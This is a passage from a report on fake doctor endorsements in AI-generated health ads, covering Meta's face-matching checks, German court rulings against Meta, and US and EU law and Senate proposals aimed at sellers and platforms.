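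None of these figures separates health ads from other scams, so they can't show what Meta earns from fake doctors.

### Whose face does Meta check?

Meta announced its facial recognition check for ads in October 2024. When Meta's software suspects that an ad is a scam and the ad seems to show a public figure included in the programme, the software compares the face with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms that the ad is a scam, Meta blocks the ad. In the European Union, public figures have to opt in.

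Because the comparison checks whose face is in the ad, not whether AI made it, it could catch genuine footage, like the clips of Amron, as well as deepfakes. But it has nothing to compare an invented doctor with, and it might not recognise Nicole James when she has been made to look 20 years older.

Meta's programme probably doesn't cover an ordinary doctor. Meta decides which public figures to include, and it mentioned only celebrities when it answered TODAY's questions about the lipedema ad. A surgeon known mainly to lipedema patients could easily be left out. The documents seen by Reuters suggest why Meta started with famous people. In 2022, the company told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands, because such scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. The check isn't reliable even for celebrities. Beth Holland still saw the lipedema ad, although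 it also showed Oprah Winfrey, an obvious candidate for protection.

### Hirschhausen's case against Meta

Eckart von Hirschhausen, the German doctor and television presenter, went to court over an AI-generated video in which he seemed to advertise a weight-loss product. heise online's *Doctor wins in court* reports that Meta removed the video when he complained, but deleted an almost identical one only after he complained again. In November 2024, the regional court in Frankfurt refused his request for an interim order to stop Meta from distributing any video with the same content.

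On 4 March 2025 the higher regional court ruled in his favour. A platform that knows about one unlawful post must look for equivalent ones and remove them. According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the victim doesn't have to send another notice. SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented Hirschhausen, says a post is equivalent if it has the same text and image, even if the resolution, crop, colour filter or frame is different. Punctuation changes or an added caption don't matter as long as the overall meaning stays the same. The court considered such searches reasonable and technically possible for Meta.

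The firm calls this an "active duty to monitor", but the duty starts with a complaint about a particular video and covers only its close copies. EU law forbids governments and courts to make platforms monitor everything their users post. The same court had taken a similar approach in January 2024. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) describes that case, in which a politician objected to a picture with an invented quotation about Germans learning Turkish.

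Such an order would have spared Amron's clinic much of the repetitive work, provided the new versions of the ad were close copies. It would help less against sellers who keep changing what the doctor says. The makers of the Philippine lotion ads paired the same footage of Vicki Belo with several scripts, and a court might well find that each had a different meaning.

The March 2025 decision can't be appealed further and appears to be the latest ruling in Hirschhausen's own case, but it hasn't ended the fraud. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Hirschhausen-Deepfakes*, reported in September 2026 that about 4,700 AI fakes of him were in circulation, a figure from the Austrian fraud-warning service Watchlist Internet. Many of these may be new videos that the order doesn't cover, so the figure doesn't prove that Meta is ignoring the court.

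A newer ruling, from September 2026, could matter more. The regional court in Frankfurt held Meta liable for fake ads on Facebook and Instagram (Landgericht Frankfurt, *Fake-Werbung*, 2026). Unknown advertisers had used a finance site's brand and its founder's name and picture to promote investments that were probably fraudulent, according to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (Nicolas, 2026). Thomas Kehl, who founded the site, Finanzfluss, discusses the lawsuit with Scheibchen (2026) in *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*.

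*Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung* (Wannenmacher, 2026) explains that the court ruled against Meta because Meta controls how the ads are delivered. This treats Meta as a participant in advertising, whereas the Hirschhausen decision treats it as a host that must react to complaints. The court found violations of personality rights, which protect a person's name and image, including a doctor's. If higher courts agree, an impersonated doctor may have a much stronger claim over sponsored ads than over ordinary posts. But the ruling isn't final, and ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) reported that Meta was considering legal steps.

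### American law reaches the seller more easily than the platform

American law already prohibits most of what the sellers do. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a drug. A moisturiser sold to soften skin is a cosmetic, but it becomes a drug if sold as a treatment for lipedema, and the seller then generally needs approval. Supplement makers may describe effects on the body's normal functions but may not claim that their products cure a disease. This probably explains why the only benefit listed in Gluco Revive's own marketing was "blood support". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against false advertising and expects companies to have scientific evidence for health claims.

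These laws apply with or without AI. Ferraro (2026) told the Senate committee in July 2026, in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, that there was no national law on deepfakes, though several states had laws against some of their uses. An FTC rule has banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies since April 2024. The agency proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals in February 2024, and Ferraro still described the extension as a proposal. The existing rule would therefore fit a fake message from Amron's clinic better than a fake of his colleague Karen Herbst.

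The makers of AI tools face less pressure than they used to. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing software could produce unlimited fake reviews. Winters sees this as a sign that the agency no longer penalizes companies whose tools help others deceive.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally shields platforms from liability for material that somebody else supplied, including paid ads. It gives less protection when a claim is about the platform's own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users pursue claims that Meta had broken its contract with them by failing to act against scam ads. Winters's organisation sued Meta in April 2026 on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., alleging among other things that Meta misled consumers about its safeguards. Section 230 may not block this suit either, because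 the complaint is partly about Meta's own statements.

Two state laws come closer to covering fake doctors. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars the developers and users of AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving advice when none is. The law applies most clearly to chatbots, and it is uncertain whether it covers a recorded video of an invented doctor selling hair oil. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 fits that case better because it requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers who don't represent a recognisable real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which a seller with a profitable video could treat as a business expense.

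None of this helps much against sellers whom nobody has identified, such as the people behind Svelta Venastra.

### In Europe, the real endorsement may be illegal too

EU rules on food and supplements forbid health claims that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. A Swedish supplement ad making such a claim would therefore have been unlawful even if Anders Tegnell or Agnes Wold really had recommended the product for its health benefits. Rules on advertising medicines to the public are similar and also cover celebrities. In August 2026, a Berlin court stopped the platform Voy from advertising a weight-loss programme with the singer Pietro Lombardi, who really was taking part, according to *Pietro Lombardi* (2026), a press release from Apothekerkammer Nordrhein, the pharmacists' chamber that brought the case.

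This could make supplement ads aimed at EU customers easier to screen. A platform could stop any ad in which an individual doctor recommends the product for its health benefits, without working out whether the doctor is real, synthetic or aware of the video. Cosmetics have no equally simple rule, so for a skin cream ad the platform would more often have to judge whether the claims are false or the doctor consented.

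The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, protects a host from liability if it doesn't know about illegal content or removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts must give users an easy way to report such content. The largest platforms must also keep a public library of their ads and reduce the risks their systems create, and can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. National courts can still order a platform to end a violation. In a case about social media profiles, OLG München's *Endurteil v. 20.01.2026* (2026) held that German law applied and that the DSA's liability rule didn't displace it.

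The EU's AI Act adds two labelling duties from 2 August 2026. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this. The Act defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, so the second duty may not cover an invented doctor. Sellers who make up cures are also unlikely to label their ads honestly. The machine-readable marks are more promising because the seller doesn't have to add them when uploading an ad. Fact-checkers used such a mark to link the nail fungus ads and one of the London hospital videos to Google's AI. However, sellers may be able to remove the mark or find a generator that ignores the rule.

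### Winters and Ferraro before the Senate

At the hearing on 29 July 2026, Amron called for more accountability for those who create and distribute AI impersonations. Winters and Ferraro, who also testified, had different ideas about where to start.

Winters wants to put most of the burden on companies. He supports the SCAM Act (S. 3774), a bill from Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno that would make platforms verify their advertisers' identities. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, given on behalf of the American Bankers Association, Benda (2026) explains that platforms would also need systems to detect impersonation. They would have to investigate reported ads within 72 hours, then tell the person who complained what they had decided within another 24 hours. Banks have an interest in shifting responsibility to platforms, but scammers also impersonate them. In a survey of 14 large banks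 that Benda cites, social media companies took almost two weeks on average to remove content impersonating the bank, and left more than a fifth of requests unanswered.

A deadline alone would not have kept new versions of the lipedema ad from appearing. Identity checks could help if they stopped the same seller from returning, but Propellerfish found forged documents and borrowed accounts already in use. The bill would therefore need to make platforms check who controls an account, not merely collect another document. Small, honest advertisers would also have to spend time and money on checks, and a platform facing penalties may reject real doctors' ads to be safe.

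Winters also wants companies to verify consent before their software clones a real person's voice or face. In 2025 Consumer Reports found that most of the major voice-cloning services it assessed lacked basic safeguards of this kind. A consent check might have made the fakes of Belo and Herbst harder to produce, but it would not affect the use of Amron's genuine clips, and sellers could switch to freely downloadable models that nobody supervises.

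Winters's other proposals deal less directly with the ads. Limits on the sale of personal data would make it harder to find people with a particular illness, though Meta's ad system can find likely buyers without a purchased list. The STOP Act, which a House committee approved 51–0, would support short holds on suspicious bank transfers. Such holds might have helped Maurine Meleck more than Holland, who could already dispute a card payment. Winters also opposes any federal ban on state AI laws. Companies complain about the patchwork of state laws, and he responds that Congress should set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

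Ferraro, a lawyer who advises clients on AI and spoke in a personal capacity, made three general recommendations and left the details to Congress. He wants more public education through places such as senior centres and pharmacies, better coordination between agencies, and wider use of technology that detects AI content or records where a file came from. He thinks the surest defence "lies between our ears". Winters considers education necessary but says it should supplement, not replace, companies' responsibility.

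The evidence on viewers supports Winters. The fake Dr Jones had the most effect on people who described themselves as careful about health information, and Ferraro's tip to look for distorted hands and odd shadows will help less as fakes improve. Ferraro's advice to distrust doctors selling things that sound too good to be true should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on spotting the fake. Records of a file's origin could confirm that a camera filmed Amron without revealing that he never endorsed the cream, and a missing record proves nothing. Better coordination would help against sellers who work across borders, but it wouldn't by itself give an agency power over a platform.

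The two men's proposals are compatible, and Ferraro's written testimony doesn't oppose the SCAM Act. The men disagree mainly about how much to expect from viewers.

No new bill appears to have come out of the hearing. The SCAM Act dates from February 2026, and the related bills listed by LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, also came before the hearing. One of those bills would create a single website for reporting scams, which Americans now report to 13 agencies. On the day of the hearing, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly wrote to nine AI companies, but their letter was about protecting older people who use chatbots. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
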